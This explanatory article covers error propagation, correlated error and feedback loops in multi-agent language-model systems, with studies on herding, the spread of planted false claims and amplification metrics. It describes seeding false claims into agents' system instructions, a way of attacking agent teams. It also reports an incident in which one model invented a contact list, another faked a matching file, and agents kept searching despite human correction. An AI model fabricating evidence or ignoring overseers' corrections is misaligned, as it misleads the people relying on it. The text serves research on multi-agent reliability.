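# Runaway feedback and error amplification among interacting language model agents

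## Feedback, amplification and damping: the basic ideas

Runaway feedback among language model agents occurs when one agent's output changes what other agents do, the effects come back to the first agent, and each pass around this loop makes the original mistake, bias or hostile move larger. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. It becomes an agent when software connects it to tools, memory or messages so that it can take a series of actions, such as searching a database, running code, ordering stock or writing to another agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a common working cycle in which the model produces a plan, the software carries out a step, and the result goes back to the model as text for the next round.

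Several agents that exchange messages or act on the same environment form a multi-agent system. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) includes both kinds of interaction in its definition. Interaction through the environment is easier to overlook, but two agents that never exchange messages still affect each other if they edit the same files or set prices in the same market.

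Suppose a research agent writes in a shared file that a supplier is unreliable. A purchasing agent reads the note and cuts its orders. The supplier responds by giving the firm's remaining orders lower priority, and deliveries arrive late. The research agent sees the late deliveries and writes a stronger warning. The first note helped produce the evidence for the second, but neither agent can see this from its own position.

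### The gain of a loop

The simplest model of such a loop fits on one line:

d(t+1) = g · d(t) + b

Here d is the deviation, the distance between where the system is and where it should be, and t counts trips around the loop. The gain, g, is the factor by which each trip multiplies the existing deviation. The term b is a small push added on each trip, such as a slight bias in the model. With b = 0.05 and no initial deviation, three values of the gain give very different results.

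| Gain | After 10 turns | After 20 turns | After 30 turns | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.48 | levels off at 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | grows by 0.05 a turn |
| 1.1 | 0.80 | 2.86 | 8.22 | grows ever faster |

At a gain of 0.9 the deviation stops at 0.5 because the loop then loses a tenth of it, or 0.05, on each turn, and the push adds the same amount. In general, with push b and gain g, the level is b/(1 − g). A system that starts at 3 instead of 0 also ends at 0.5. A state to which a repeated process keeps returning from different starting points is called an attractor. At a gain of 1.1 the deviation does not settle in this way, and removing the push after 30 turns would not stop it from growing, because the loop amplifies the deviation that already exists.

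Damping is anything that lowers the gain or stops the loop. A gain below one prevents runaway growth, but the final deviation can still be large. If a reviewer removes a tenth of the deviation on every turn, a gain of 1.1 becomes 0.99, and the deviation still climbs towards 5, a hundred times the push. Removing a fifth lowers the gain to 0.88 and the final deviation to about 0.42.

In 2011, two Amazon sellers' pricing programs formed a feedback loop with a known gain and pushed the price of a biology textbook to $23,698,655.93. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out the rules in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), in the AI Incident Database. Once a day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and some hours later the other reset its own to 1.270589 times that new price. The first rule was a sensible way to undercut a rival slightly. Eisen guessed that the higher-priced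 seller did not own the book and needed a margin to buy it elsewhere, which would also be sensible. Together, the rules gave the loop a gain of about 1.268 a day, enough to double the price roughly every three days. The rise ended when somebody noticed, and the cheaper copy fell to $106.23. The loop did not require a language model or any intention by either seller to raise the price without limit.

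With many agents, a matrix of influences replaces the single number g. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) assigns each agent a level of false belief. Each round, it multiplies these levels by a matrix of how readily each agent adopts the others' claims, then adds new errors. Errors grow if the matrix's spectral radius, roughly the long-run growth factor per round, exceeds one. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) splits this factor into adoption and correction, so early growth requires agents to adopt an error faster than they drop it.

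These models describe the early stage of a process. The share of agents who believe a false claim cannot exceed 100 per cent, so growth must eventually slow, often ending in a false consensus, where most of the group keeps believing the same wrong claim. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) states that its results are exact only for the linear equation it assumes, and that applying them to a working group of models requires separate measurements of that group. It adds that late correction can itself destabilise the group, much as adjusting a shower tap again before the water responds makes the temperature swing between too hot and too cold.

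### Three processes called amplification

Researchers use "amplification" for error propagation, correlated error and true feedback. These can look alike from outside because each can leave a group confidently wrong, but their causes and remedies differ.

Error propagation means that an agent adopts another agent's mistake and builds on it. The mistake does not have to return to the agent that made it. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite asked it ten factual questions about the original article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. Each rewrite lost information that the next one could not restore, and no rewrite affected an earlier one.

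Researchers can detect propagation by comparing an agent's answers with and without another agent's message. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, gave a receiving agent the same question and evidence with the other agent's message hidden, shown as written, or shown with its conclusion reversed. If an error appears only when the message is visible and matches the sender's particular wrong answer, it came through the message.

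Agents can make correlated errors without exchanging messages, because they share a model, training data or information. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice among the three wrong options. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

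Correlated error limits what a vote can correct. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions. The models never interacted, so they could not have passed mistakes to one another, but a researcher could not tell this from the vote alone. Running agents separately distinguishes the two kinds of error, because it removes propagated error and leaves correlated error in place.

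In true feedback, a change returns to its source and causes more change in the same direction. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that best isolates this effect. It adapted Music Lab, a 2006 study in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs with or without seeing earlier visitors' choices. In turn, each agent picked four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In an "independent world", agents could not see each other's choices. In eight parallel worlds, they saw how many recommendations each song had collected so far, and in another eight, the songs were also listed in order of popularity. The researchers repeated this with 13 models, using about 168,000 agents in all.

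The design separates shared taste from imitation. A song that does well in the independent world reflects a taste that copies of the model share. If the ranking is different in a world with visible counts, that shows that agents follow one another. Evidence for a feedback loop comes from comparing the parallel worlds, which have the same model, songs and rules. If recommendations lead to more recommendations, small chance differences among the first agents grow, and different worlds end up with different hits.

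Worlds with visible counts drifted apart for every model, while two random halves of an independent world barely differed. When the list was in order of popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did, again for all 13 models. Models with higher scores on a general capability index followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level. But following the crowd less did not reliably bring popularity back towards independent taste. In the human data, popularity moved back during the second half of 15 of the 16 worlds, whereas among the models this movement averaged close to zero with the ordered list.

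The comparison with humans is rough because people heard music while the models read lyrics. Recommended songs also can't be marked wrong, so the measure is how far a model's choices move from what the same model prefers on its own, which is enough to detect a feedback loop.

One incident can contain all three processes. Copies of a model may share a misconception, pass it on in messages, and then treat the growing agreement as new evidence.

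### Chains, stars and meshes

Whether an error can return to its source depends on the topology, meaning which agents receive messages from which others. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a star, all communication runs through one central agent. In a mesh, every agent reads every other agent's output. Stars and meshes can produce feedback, but a simple chain cannot unless its last agent is connected back to its first.

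*Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Parks and Alharthi, 2026) found, in a small test, that a chain of agents made larger errors than a star or a mesh. The agents updated a record, which included a running number, through 12 steps of fixed rules. The chain used one agent per step. The star used four, with a judge combining their proposals, and in the mesh four agents criticised each other's proposals before voting. Summed over the steps, the chain's error was about 1.7 times that of the other two.

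They attribute this to averaging. If each agent makes small random errors, averaging four independent attempts halves the typical error at each step, because it divides random error by the square root of the number of attempts. A chain passes each error on in full, without averaging. But when the researchers deliberately altered the input, the star's final result moved nearly twice as far as the chain's. These results come from one small model on one task, so the ranking may not carry over to others. The averaging argument also assumes that the agents' mistakes are independent, and Kim and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this for agents built on similar models.

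### What the early risk reports expected

Two reports from 2025 described much of the concern before there was much direct evidence for it. In one, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and colleagues describe a feedback loop as a cycle in which a system's output becomes part of its input, and stress that it can dampen behaviour as well as amplify it. When agents interact, one agent's action changes the environment and what the others do, which then changes the first agent's next action. Their best-known example is the 2010 Flash Crash in US share trading.

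Hammond and colleagues worry most about the speed of automated agents. Competition rewards agents that act faster than their overseers can, which leaves people little time to react when a loop starts. They therefore suggest enforced pauses when behaviour leaves set limits, on the principle of a circuit breaker. They also point out that agents may all sell at once because they read the same signal and follow similar strategies, and that this correlated behaviour can start a loop. A small outside change, such as the arrival of new agents, can create or destroy attractors, so that a system that has behaved well for a long time shifts abruptly. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that most research on these dynamics had used small, abstract games and simple learning programs.

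The report by Reid and colleagues, from the Gradient Institute, is about agents inside a single organisation. Its central expectation is that a language model agent given a mistaken figure by another agent will "typically" accept it uncritically and work from it, because it lacks the broad sense of context that might lead a human colleague to question the figure. They reason from the uneven abilities of language models, which can do expert analysis and then fail at something trivial. In their invented example, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks.

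In the example, the false number stays at 105,000 throughout and only the harm from acting on it grows, although the report says that such an error grows at every step. This is error propagation, and a single check on the forecast would have stopped it. Reid and colleagues describe true feedback in discussing conformity, where agents change their answers because others disagree, and the pressure on the remaining agents increases as more of them agree. They distinguish this from the shared blind spots of agents built on the same model, and they note that voting or averaging can sometimes correct individual errors.

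The expectation that agents will accept each other's messages uncritically rests on an argument and an illustration, and Gong and colleagues' experiment is an early test of it. Across five receiving models and five sets of tasks, seeing the other agent's message turned 11.1 per cent of otherwise correct answers into wrong ones. In the worst combination of model and tasks, the share was 32 per cent. These figures include cases in which the message was right, so the share must be higher when the message is wrong. In 77 of 82 harmful cases the researchers examined, the receiver had copied the sender's specific wrong answer. Labelling the message "unverified tool output" made no detectable difference, and neither did an instruction to put the evidence first.

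Yet teams are useful in large part because agents readily accept each other's messages. When the sender was right, removing its message lowered the receiver's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. An agent that distrusted every message would avoid the planning disaster but lose most of the benefit of working in a team. Later sections examine whether the Gradient Institute's expectation holds in larger groups, where an agent that accepts a false claim can also pass it on.

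## A single false claim in a team of software agents

When an agent accepts a false claim and passes it on, the next agent can do the same, and the team may build a whole project on one mistake. In *From Spark to Fire*, Yizhe Xie and colleagues at the City University of Macau set up small teams of agents with roles such as product manager, architect, engineer and reviewer, planted one false claim, and recorded which agents used it. They also wrote an equation for the spread that can be used to calculate how sceptical the agents would have to be for the claim to die out.

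### What counts as adopting a claim

Xie and colleagues track the smallest statement that is wrong by the standards of the task, such as the claim that a program needs version 2 of a software library when it needs version 1. An agent adopts the claim if its output states, implies or depends on it. An engineer agent that writes code for version 2 has adopted the claim even if it never mentions the version. Mentioning the claim only to reject it does not count as adopting it.

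Excluding messages that mention a false claim only to reject it can change a study's result. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), three agents planned a trip, two of them with errors planted in their instructions. The automated judge marked agents as hallucinating when they had only reported a teammate's error, so a team that caught mistakes could look as if it were spreading them.

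Coverage, S(t), is the probability that an agent holds the claim in round t, averaged across the team. Researchers estimate it by repeating a task many times and measuring the share of agents that have adopted the claim. The team has reached false consensus when coverage rises above a chosen threshold and stays there for a set number of rounds, so a claim that most agents repeat once and then correct does not qualify.

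### The equation for the spread

The adoption probability β is the chance that one message from an agent that has adopted the claim leads its reader to adopt the claim in the next round. The recovery rate δ is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it during a round, whether by forgetting it, correcting itself or checking an outside source. The message graph A is a table whose entry a_ij is 1 if agent i reads agent j's messages and 0 otherwise.

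Write s_j(t) for the probability that j holds the claim in round t. Then j's message fails to persuade i with probability 1 − β·s_j(t). If messages act independently, multiplying these terms for everyone i reads gives the chance that all of them fail, and one minus the product is the chance that at least one succeeds. An agent that already holds the claim keeps it with probability 1 − δ. Together, these give the update rule:

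s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) · s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) · [1 − ∏_j (1 − β · a_ij · s_j(t))]

Early on, few agents hold the claim and every s is small. The factor 1 − s_i(t) is then close to one, and two messages rarely succeed at the same time, so the expression in square brackets is close to β times the sum of the neighbours' probabilities. This leaves a linear rule for the whole list of probabilities:

s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ) · I + β · A] · s(t)

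Here I is the identity matrix. The dominant growth factor per round is 1 − δ + β·ρ(A), where ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the graph. This factor acts as the gain, and it exceeds one exactly when β·ρ(A) > δ.

The spectral radius, ρ, measures how fast the number of possible message routes grows. In a full mesh of five agents, each agent writes to the four others, so the number of routes quadruples every round and ρ = 4. In a star with four workers, the hub writes to all four, but each worker writes only to the hub. The number of routes quadruples every two rounds, or doubles every round on average, so ρ = 2.

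For the five-agent mesh, Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. The product β·ρ is 1.48, about 59 times δ. If one agent holds the claim at the start, after one round it still holds the claim with probability 0.975, and each of the other four has adopted it with probability 0.37, so the expected number of adopters is 2.46. The linear rule is already inaccurate by the second round, when it predicts six adopters in a team of five. The full rule gives 3.9 after two rounds and 4.6 after three, and coverage levels off at 97 per cent.

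Other values of β and δ in the same mesh give the following results.

| Adoption probability β | Recovery rate δ | Early growth per round | Long-run coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 0.025 | 2.46 | 97% |
| 0.10 | 0.025 | 1.38 | 93% |
| 0.37 | 0.50 | 1.98 | 54% |
| 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.48 | 23% |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0% |

Scepticism alone would stop the early growth only if β fell below 0.00625, so that fewer than one message in 160 succeeded. Better recovery alone cannot stop it, because δ is a probability and cannot exceed one, while β·ρ is 1.48. Even if every agent dropped the claim after a single round, each would already have passed it to more than one other agent on average. Cutting β from 0.37 to 0.10 slows the spread but barely changes how many agents end up holding the claim, because agents that adopt it almost never drop it. Modest improvements in both β and δ work better than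 a large improvement in either one.

### How much the fitted numbers can bear

The values 0.37 and 0.025 came from calibrating the equation with a random, meaningless codeword, not a false claim. The researchers gave the codeword to one agent and counted another agent as a carrier when its output contained that exact codeword. They ran 20 trials of five rounds for each topology. The fitted β therefore measures how readily agents repeat a harmless string. Agents may be less likely to repeat a statement they have reason to doubt, or more likely to repeat one that looks useful for their task.

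The fit is also a weak test of the equation. For each topology, the researchers adjusted two parameters to match four average coverage values, and many S-shaped curves would pass close to four points.

The fitted β also varied with the topology, even though the numbers of agents and rounds stayed the same. It was 0.92 in a one-way chain, 0.67 in a star and 0.37 in a mesh, where every agent read four others. This variation suggests that β reflects more than how easily an agent takes up a claim, which should be roughly constant across topologies. The product β·ρ, which determines early growth, was 1.34 for the star and 1.48 for the mesh, although the mesh's spectral radius ρ is twice the star's. One possible explanation is that an agent with more messages to read gives each of them less weight.

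Limiting links between agents is common advice, but whether it slows a claim's early spread can depend on how senders' influence is divided. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) study a similar model in which agents can also reject a claim before passing it on. They prove that extra links make the claim spread faster at first if every link has a fixed strength. If each sender instead divides a fixed amount of influence among its readers, early growth is the same for every topology in which each agent writes to at least one other.

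Their simulations also show that crossing the threshold does not make a large cascade certain. In networks of 32 agents, the claim reached seven or more agents in only about 20 per cent of runs with a growth factor of 1.20, and in about 5 per cent with a factor of 0.64. When a claim starts with one agent, chance often determines how far it spreads, and the equation in *From Spark to Fire* describes only the average.

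### Cascades without a loop

A strictly one-way chain has a spectral radius of zero, because every route ends at the last agent. The product β·ρ is therefore zero and cannot exceed δ, so the condition predicts no sustained growth. Yet in the calibration runs the codeword reached 92 per cent of the chain's agents by the fifth round. With β at 0.92, a claim has about a 72 per cent chance of passing through all four handoffs at the first attempt.

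The prediction and the result are compatible, because the spectral radius describes only growth through loops. In a chain of five agents, an error that survives four handoffs makes every agent wrong, and the last agent's output is usually what the user receives. In the comparison by Parks and Alharthi, too, a measure based on the spectral radius ranked the error-prone chain as the most stable topology. The condition β·ρ(A) > δ therefore tests for feedback, and a team that doesn't meet it can still deliver a wrong result. A chain can also weaken an error if later agents correct it.

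### One planted error in six frameworks

In the main experiment, Xie and colleagues used six frameworks, software packages for building teams of agents. LangChain and MetaGPT ran as chains, LangGraph and CrewAI as stars, and AutoGen and CAMEL as meshes. The seeded error was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. The researchers put it in the system instructions of the first agent to act. These standing instructions give a model its role and rules before the work begins.

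Planting the same claim in all six teams gave them the same starting point. It also largely rules out correlated error, since agents are unlikely to invent the same notice independently.

Every agent adopted the claim in five frameworks, and in LangChain an average of 89.2 per cent did. The claim moved down the chains one step at a time. In the stars, the share of agents holding it jumped once the hub adopted it and sent it to the workers. In the meshes, it reached every agent within about three messages. These teams had only three or four agents, so full adoption took two or three successful transfers.

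All six teams included a reviewer or an agent with a similar role. In LangChain the reviewer saw only what earlier agents had produced, and in CrewAI it answered the manager without reading the other workers' messages directly. A reviewer can confirm that the code matches the design and the design matches the specification, and still miss a false premise all three share. Reviewers in the meshes read the full conversation and still adopted the false claim.

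*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), the Gradient Institute's second report on agent teams, describes a study by Barrak that supports the same conclusion without relying on a planted notice. In a team with a planner, an executor and a critic, a flawed plan at the first step was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier errors. Adding a reviewer should increase δ only if the reviewer can find out that the claim is false.

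### Hubs and workers

In the two star frameworks, all agents adopted the claim when the researchers gave it to the hub. When they gave it to a worker instead, adoption was 9.7 per cent in LangGraph and 15.9 per cent in CrewAI.

Xie and colleagues explain the gap with the graph's leading eigenvector, a list of weights that measure how much a seed at each position contributes to early growth. In a star with three workers, the hub's weight is about 1.7 times a worker's, but the measured gap was roughly tenfold in LangGraph and sixfold in CrewAI. The gap is even harder to explain given the fitted values for the star, in which a worker's message has a 67 per cent chance of persuading the hub in each round. At that rate, a claim that started with a worker should soon have reached everyone.

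The paper attributes the low rates to the LangGraph supervisor blocking the claim, but they could also have another explanation. In a team of four, a single adopter gives a rate of 25 per cent, so if the count included the seeded worker, that worker must often have failed to adopt the claim itself. In LangGraph, only the worker that the supervisor selects is active at any step, so some seeded workers may have had little part in the task. The experiment gives good reason to check what a hub reads and sends, but it is weaker evidence that a hub protects the team from its workers' mistakes.

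### Correcting the error late

A mistake in an early specification can shape the design, the code and the tests that follow, so correcting it later means revising all of them. Xie and colleagues call this "consensus inertia". To measure it, they corrected the mistake at different steps and counted the rounds of contaminated work the agents had already produced. The average was 1.0 round at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6.

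These figures measure how much work would need repair. The count stops when the correction arrives, so it does not show whether agents resisted the correction. Some increase is unavoidable, because the longer a team works from a false claim, the more contaminated work it produces.

An error may also be harder to correct later because it has changed form. A reader can check a wrong figure against its source, but a conclusion based on that figure may no longer contain it. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar placed false figures at the start of a chain of agents. Later agents used the figures in calculations, turned the results into prose and finally approved them as conclusions. The probability that an error escaped detection was 24.6 per cent at the first handoff and 48.3 per cent at the next.

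In 2025, in a public experiment called the AI Village, where models from several companies work together on shared projects, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. According to Reid and colleagues, other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over four days, although people repeatedly told them that it did not exist. Each agent spent more than eight hours on the search before a person ended it.

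The false claim led to the file, and the file then served as evidence for the claim, so this was feedback as well as error propagation. The agents came from different companies, so using different models did not prevent it. This is only one incident, and the models are now more than a year old. But it shows agents that carried on after hearing the correction, which the count of contaminated rounds does not. Reid and colleagues point out that existing tests measure how easily agents switch to a wrong answer, but rarely how hard it is to correct them afterwards.

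### Planted claims and ordinary mistakes

Unlike the list in the AI Village, the notice in the six frameworks did not arise spontaneously. Its place in the system instructions probably made it more persuasive than an ordinary mistake, because developers train models to give such instructions special authority. The instructions also stay in place, so the first agent reads the notice again if it acts again. The false claim is therefore a constant push as well as an initial deviation, whereas an agent that misreads a document has no standing instruction to repeat the error.

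The paper's other experiments suggest that this matters a lot. When Xie and colleagues put a plain false claim into an ordinary message, it reached the team's final product in almost no runs for most combinations of framework and task. The main exception was MetaGPT on multi-step mathematics, where the claim reached the final product in 46.7 per cent of runs. These tests used different claims and measured the final product instead of the share of agents, so the rates are not directly comparable with the 100 per cent above. Deliberate attacks succeeded far more often than plain claims. The researchers also built a defence that checks messages between agents.

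*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* provides a more direct comparison by testing the same six-agent team with and without planted claims. The agents used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max and exchanged answers to factual questions for five rounds. Without planted claims, the rate of false claims in the last round was 0.94 times the rate in the first. With one compromised agent introducing false claims at the start, the ratio was 1.28. The estimated number of further adoptions per false claim was 0.34 without planted claims and 1.04 with them.

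The team therefore reduced its own mistakes slightly and amplified the planted ones. The amplification, at 1.04, was barely above the threshold, and the rate of false adoption fell from 18.3 to 15.0 per cent between the first two rounds of the seeded runs. Testing a team with planted errors can give the wrong answer about whether it amplifies or reduces ordinary ones.

One reason may be that planted claims often meet no contrary evidence. Niu and colleagues tested this in an artificial setting. They gave six copies of grok-4.3 fictional questions, told each copy how reliable its own source was, and described a false report from another agent as 80 per cent reliable. Two of the six sources were less reliable than the report. One third of the agents that saw the report adopted it, whether each agent had two, four or five neighbours. In the runs that continued until the spread stopped, the claim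 reached 20 per cent of the other agents in a ring and 33 per cent in the denser networks.

All 420 decisions followed the stated reliabilities exactly, so the experiment tested whether agents follow a rule and could not estimate how often they pick up one another's spontaneous errors, as Niu and colleagues acknowledge. More links exposed more agents to the false claim, but better evidence limited its spread, because agents that had such evidence kept the right answer however many links there were. The data-source notice could spread further because the other agents apparently had nothing that contradicted it.

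*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) plants its factual errors by changing a single name, relation, date or quantity in an existing text. This makes them more like the mistakes that models make, and it avoids giving them the authority of an instruction.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead traced errors backwards through 95 recorded runs that had failed without anyone planting an error. The error typically passed through five steps before it became visible. Most often, an agent formed a false belief about the task and sent it to another agent, which acted on it. In the runs from Magentic-One, one of the agent systems in the sample, only 7 per cent of the errors began as an invented fact, and 90 per cent of the runs contained evidence against the error that the agents did not use. Because the sample included only failed runs, it does not show how often other teams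 noticed such evidence in time.

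## How much agent teams amplify errors: three measurement studies

Tracing errors back through failed runs shows how they spread, but measuring amplification also requires successful runs and a baseline for comparison. Researchers usually report an amplification factor, which is the error of a group, or of its final output, divided by the error of a single agent or of the first output. Published factors range from well below 1, which means less error than the baseline, to 17.2. Much of that range comes from researchers dividing different quantities.

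### Five designs on the same budget

The figure of 17.2 comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a large study in which researchers at Google and MIT compared a single agent with four kinds of team. (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, whose first author is also called Kim, is by a different group.) In an independent team, three agents work without exchanging messages, and a final step merges their results. In a centralised team, a coordinator gives work to three agents and reviews what they return. In a decentralised team, three agents, connected in a mesh, debate for three rounds. A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its workers can also message each other.

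The current version covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a design and a set of test tasks. The six sets of tasks involve financial analysis, web research, office work, crafting objects in the game Minecraft, repairing software and working at a command line. The models include GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every design had the same average budget of about 4,800 tokens, or word fragments, per task. Equal budgets keep a team from outperforming a single agent just by using more tokens, but they also leave fewer tokens for each agent in the team. A team can therefore do worse than a single agent even if no error has spread.

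Results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator raised the success rate from a single agent's 34.9 per cent to 63.1 per cent, a relative gain of 80.8 per cent. On the Minecraft tasks, all four kinds of team did worse than the single agent, and independent teams lowered the success rate from 56.8 to 17.0 per cent, a relative loss of 70.0 per cent. In financial analysis, agents can study a company's revenue, costs and market separately and combine their findings later. Crafting in Minecraft is harder to divide because each step changes the inventory that the next step uses.

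Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation to predict success from the model, the task and the way the team works. It accounts for about 37 per cent of the variation among configurations held back from the fitting (R² = 0.373). The first version, with 180 configurations and four sets of tasks, had an R² of 0.513. The equation is better at ranking designs than at predicting success rates, and they report that it selected the best design in 87 per cent of held-out cases, against 20 per cent for random choice. But for all three newer models tested on web research, it wrongly selected the hybrid design when a centralised or decentralised team did better.

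Once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of a set of tasks, adding more agents tends to help little or not at all. This result held up best in the statistical checks.

### Two factors with the same name

Kim and colleagues define two amplification factors. The task-level factor is the team's probability of failing a task divided by a single agent's. They derive the trace-level factor by analysing the tokens in execution traces, which record what agents wrote and did while working on the task, and they set the single agent's value at 1. The figures of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones are trace-level factors.

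The published success rates, which average the four original sets of tasks, are enough to work out the task-level factor for each design.

| Design | Success rate | Failure rate | Task-level factor | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 53.4% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 63.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 52.3% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 53.7% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
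| Hybrid | 45.2% | 54.8% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Independent teams therefore failed about 18 per cent more often than a single agent, while the other designs failed about as often as the single agent. A task-level factor of 17.2 would be impossible, because the single agent failed 53.4 per cent of the time and even a team that failed every task would have a factor of only 1.87.

The trace-level factor is also a poor predictor of team success. Decentralised teams had the second-highest factor, 7.8, and the highest success rate. In the first version of the study, a high trace-level factor was associated with worse results on tasks that required many tools, but this relation was no longer statistically significant with six sets of tasks. Each design has the same trace-level factor for all tasks, so it is hard to separate the factor's effect from the effects of other differences between designs.

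On a third measure in the same study, teams whose agents checked one another had a factual error rate 22.7 per cent below the single agent's, which would be a factor of 0.77. Independent teams had a rate 4.6 per cent above the single agent's, or a factor of 1.05. Independent teams also contradicted themselves, made calculation errors and left out context at rates within the range for single agents. The same experiments thus give independent teams a factor of 17.2, 1.18 or 1.05, depending on how error is defined.

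Google's own summary popularised the largest of these. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, describe error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. They say that independent agents work "without talking" and that their errors "cascaded unchecked". But agents that exchange no messages can't pass errors to one another, only into the merged answer. The trace-level analysis of these teams therefore can't have detected feedback or one agent adopting another's mistake.

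Some errors did come from agents acting on each other's output, though these effects were much smaller than one would expect from the factor of 17.2. Kim and colleagues counted coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicts over who should do what. The rate was zero in independent teams, 1.8 per cent in centralised teams, 3.2 per cent in decentralised teams and 12.4 per cent in hybrid teams. Hybrid teams also made more numerical errors than single agents, because rounding errors passed from agent to agent.

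### Amplification without interaction

A team can fail far more often than any of its members even if the members never affect one another. Suppose that five agents each write one part of a report, each part has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, and one wrong part makes the whole report fail. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five parts are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77.4 per cent. The report therefore fails about 22.6 per cent of the time, roughly 4.5 times the failure rate of a single part.

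Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, gives the error amplification factor for n subtasks that each fail with probability p as (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p, which never exceeds n. For five subtasks, the factor falls as p rises.

| Failure rate of one subtask | Chance that at least one of five fails | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 4.9 |
| 5% | 22.6% | 4.5 |
| 20% | 67.2% | 3.4 |
| 50% | 96.9% | 1.9 |

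Weaker agents can therefore have a lower amplification factor, because their higher error rate leaves less room for the team to do worse. The factor depends even more on what the team is compared with. A single agent that wrote all five parts, with the same 5 per cent risk on each, would also fail 22.6 per cent of the time. The team's factor is therefore 4.5 when compared with an agent writing one part, but exactly 1 when compared with an agent writing all five.

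The factor given by the formula cannot exceed n, which is another reason not to read 17.2 as a ratio of failure rates. The independent teams had three agents, so if each agent handled one subtask, the factor could be at most 3. Banu takes the gap between 17.2 and 4.4 as support for the idea that a central checker stops some errors, but warns against putting these values into the formula because they combine many kinds of tasks.

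Independent work can also reduce errors. If three agents that are each wrong 5 per cent of the time answer the same question and the majority decides, the group is wrong only about 0.7 per cent of the time, a factor of 0.15 relative to a single agent. Correlated errors usually make the real benefit smaller. The agents do not interact in this example or in the five-part report. The factor depends on whether the final result needs every agent to be right or only most of them.

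### A chain in which the measured error fell

In a chain, by contrast, errors can spread from one agent to the next. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains on ten topics, including photosynthesis, the Roman Empire and black holes. Half the chains had two agents and half had three. Each agent received the original question and its predecessors' answers, then wrote a new answer. The researchers split every answer into small factual claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1 for hallucination, meaning content that sounds plausible but lacks factual support. Each claim's score combined a comparison with reference facts and a rating by a language model. An answer's score was the average of its claims' scores.

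In the chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, an amplification factor of 0.64. In the chains of two, the factor was 0.84. Of the individual claims the researchers followed from one agent to the next, 7.3 per cent became worse and 54.6 per cent were corrected or weakened. These results are direct evidence against the idea that passing work between agents must multiply mistakes.

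However, factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 in the chains of three agents. If the later agents had only replaced false claims with true ones, accuracy should have risen, so they must also have damaged or removed correct material, or added new mistakes.

Because the hallucination score is an average, it can fall without any correction. An answer with ten claims, six scoring 0 and four scoring 1, averages 0.40. If the next agent deletes two of the claims that score 1 and changes nothing else, the average falls to two out of eight, or 0.25. The new score is 0.63 times the old one, almost the same ratio as in the study, but the reader has learned nothing new. Vagueness can also lower the score. An agent that changes "the Western Roman Empire fell in 486" to "fell in the fifth century" removes an error without supplying the right year, 476.

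The lower score seems to reflect a mixture of real correction and lost content, as Jamshidi and colleagues also conclude. Deleted and "overcorrected" claims together made up 15.2 per cent of the transitions. An overcorrected claim is a correct one that a later agent distorted or needlessly removed. The token counts cannot show whether later answers were shorter, because they combine what an agent read with what it wrote.

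Their comparison methods provide a further check.

| Method | Hallucination score | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.418 | 0.792 |
| Same model revises its own answer | 0.371 | 0.781 |
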